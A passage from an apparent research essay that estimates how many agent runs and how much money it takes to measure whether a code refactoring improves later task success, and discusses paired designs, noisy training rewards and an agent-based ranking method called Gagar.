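Suppose that a refactoring raises success by 5.6 points, as much as agents lost in SWE-Maintain by working on their own code. For that to stand two standard errors above zero, the standard error has to be 2.8 points. At a success rate of 50%, this takes

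n = 2 · 0.5 · 0.5 / 0.028² ≈ 640

runs on each version, or 1,280 in total. Even then, a real effect of this size would reach significance only about half the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 1,250 runs on each version.

Scoring one refactoring with 1,280 runs would cost about $580 with GPT-5.4 Mini and about $1,930 with GPT-5.5, based on the average cost of a checkpoint in SlopCodeBench. Eight attempts at the same refactoring task could share the runs on the original code, but they would still need 5,760 runs in total.

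Using the same tasks on both versions reduces noise, because a hard task is hard on either. The confidence interval that Pan and colleagues report implies a standard error of about 0.8 points, compared with about 1.6 for independent runs. Halving the standard error cuts the number of runs needed to a quarter, so a similar gain here would reduce 640 runs to about 160. Those runs should cover many different tasks, because sixteen attempts at each of ten tasks would only measure how well the refactoring suits those ten. But few modules have a hundred suitable later changes in their history.

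Training can also tolerate more noise than an experiment, because errors in individual rewards partly cancel over thousands of updates. With ten runs per refactoring, a refactoring that is truly 5.6 points better than another would score higher only about 60% of the time. Whether a model could learn from such a weak signal at an affordable cost is an open question. One later task may also be too few to show the benefit. In Fowler's example from the first section, a clean-up makes up for the effort it took only with the third feature, and a reward based on sequences of three tasks would triple the number of runs.

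Asking an agent to compare the attempts takes much less compute. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) describes Gagar, a training method in which a grading agent inspects the attempts that pass the tests, runs its own checks and ranks them, allowing ties when the evidence is unclear. Training was more stable than with a pass-or-fail reward, and the trained agent used fewer steps and tokens. The ranking is again a prediction about maintainability and has the weaknesses of any model judge. A team could check it by running the full before-and-after test on a small sample of refactorings and counting how often the higher-ranked attempt was also the one that made later tasks easier.
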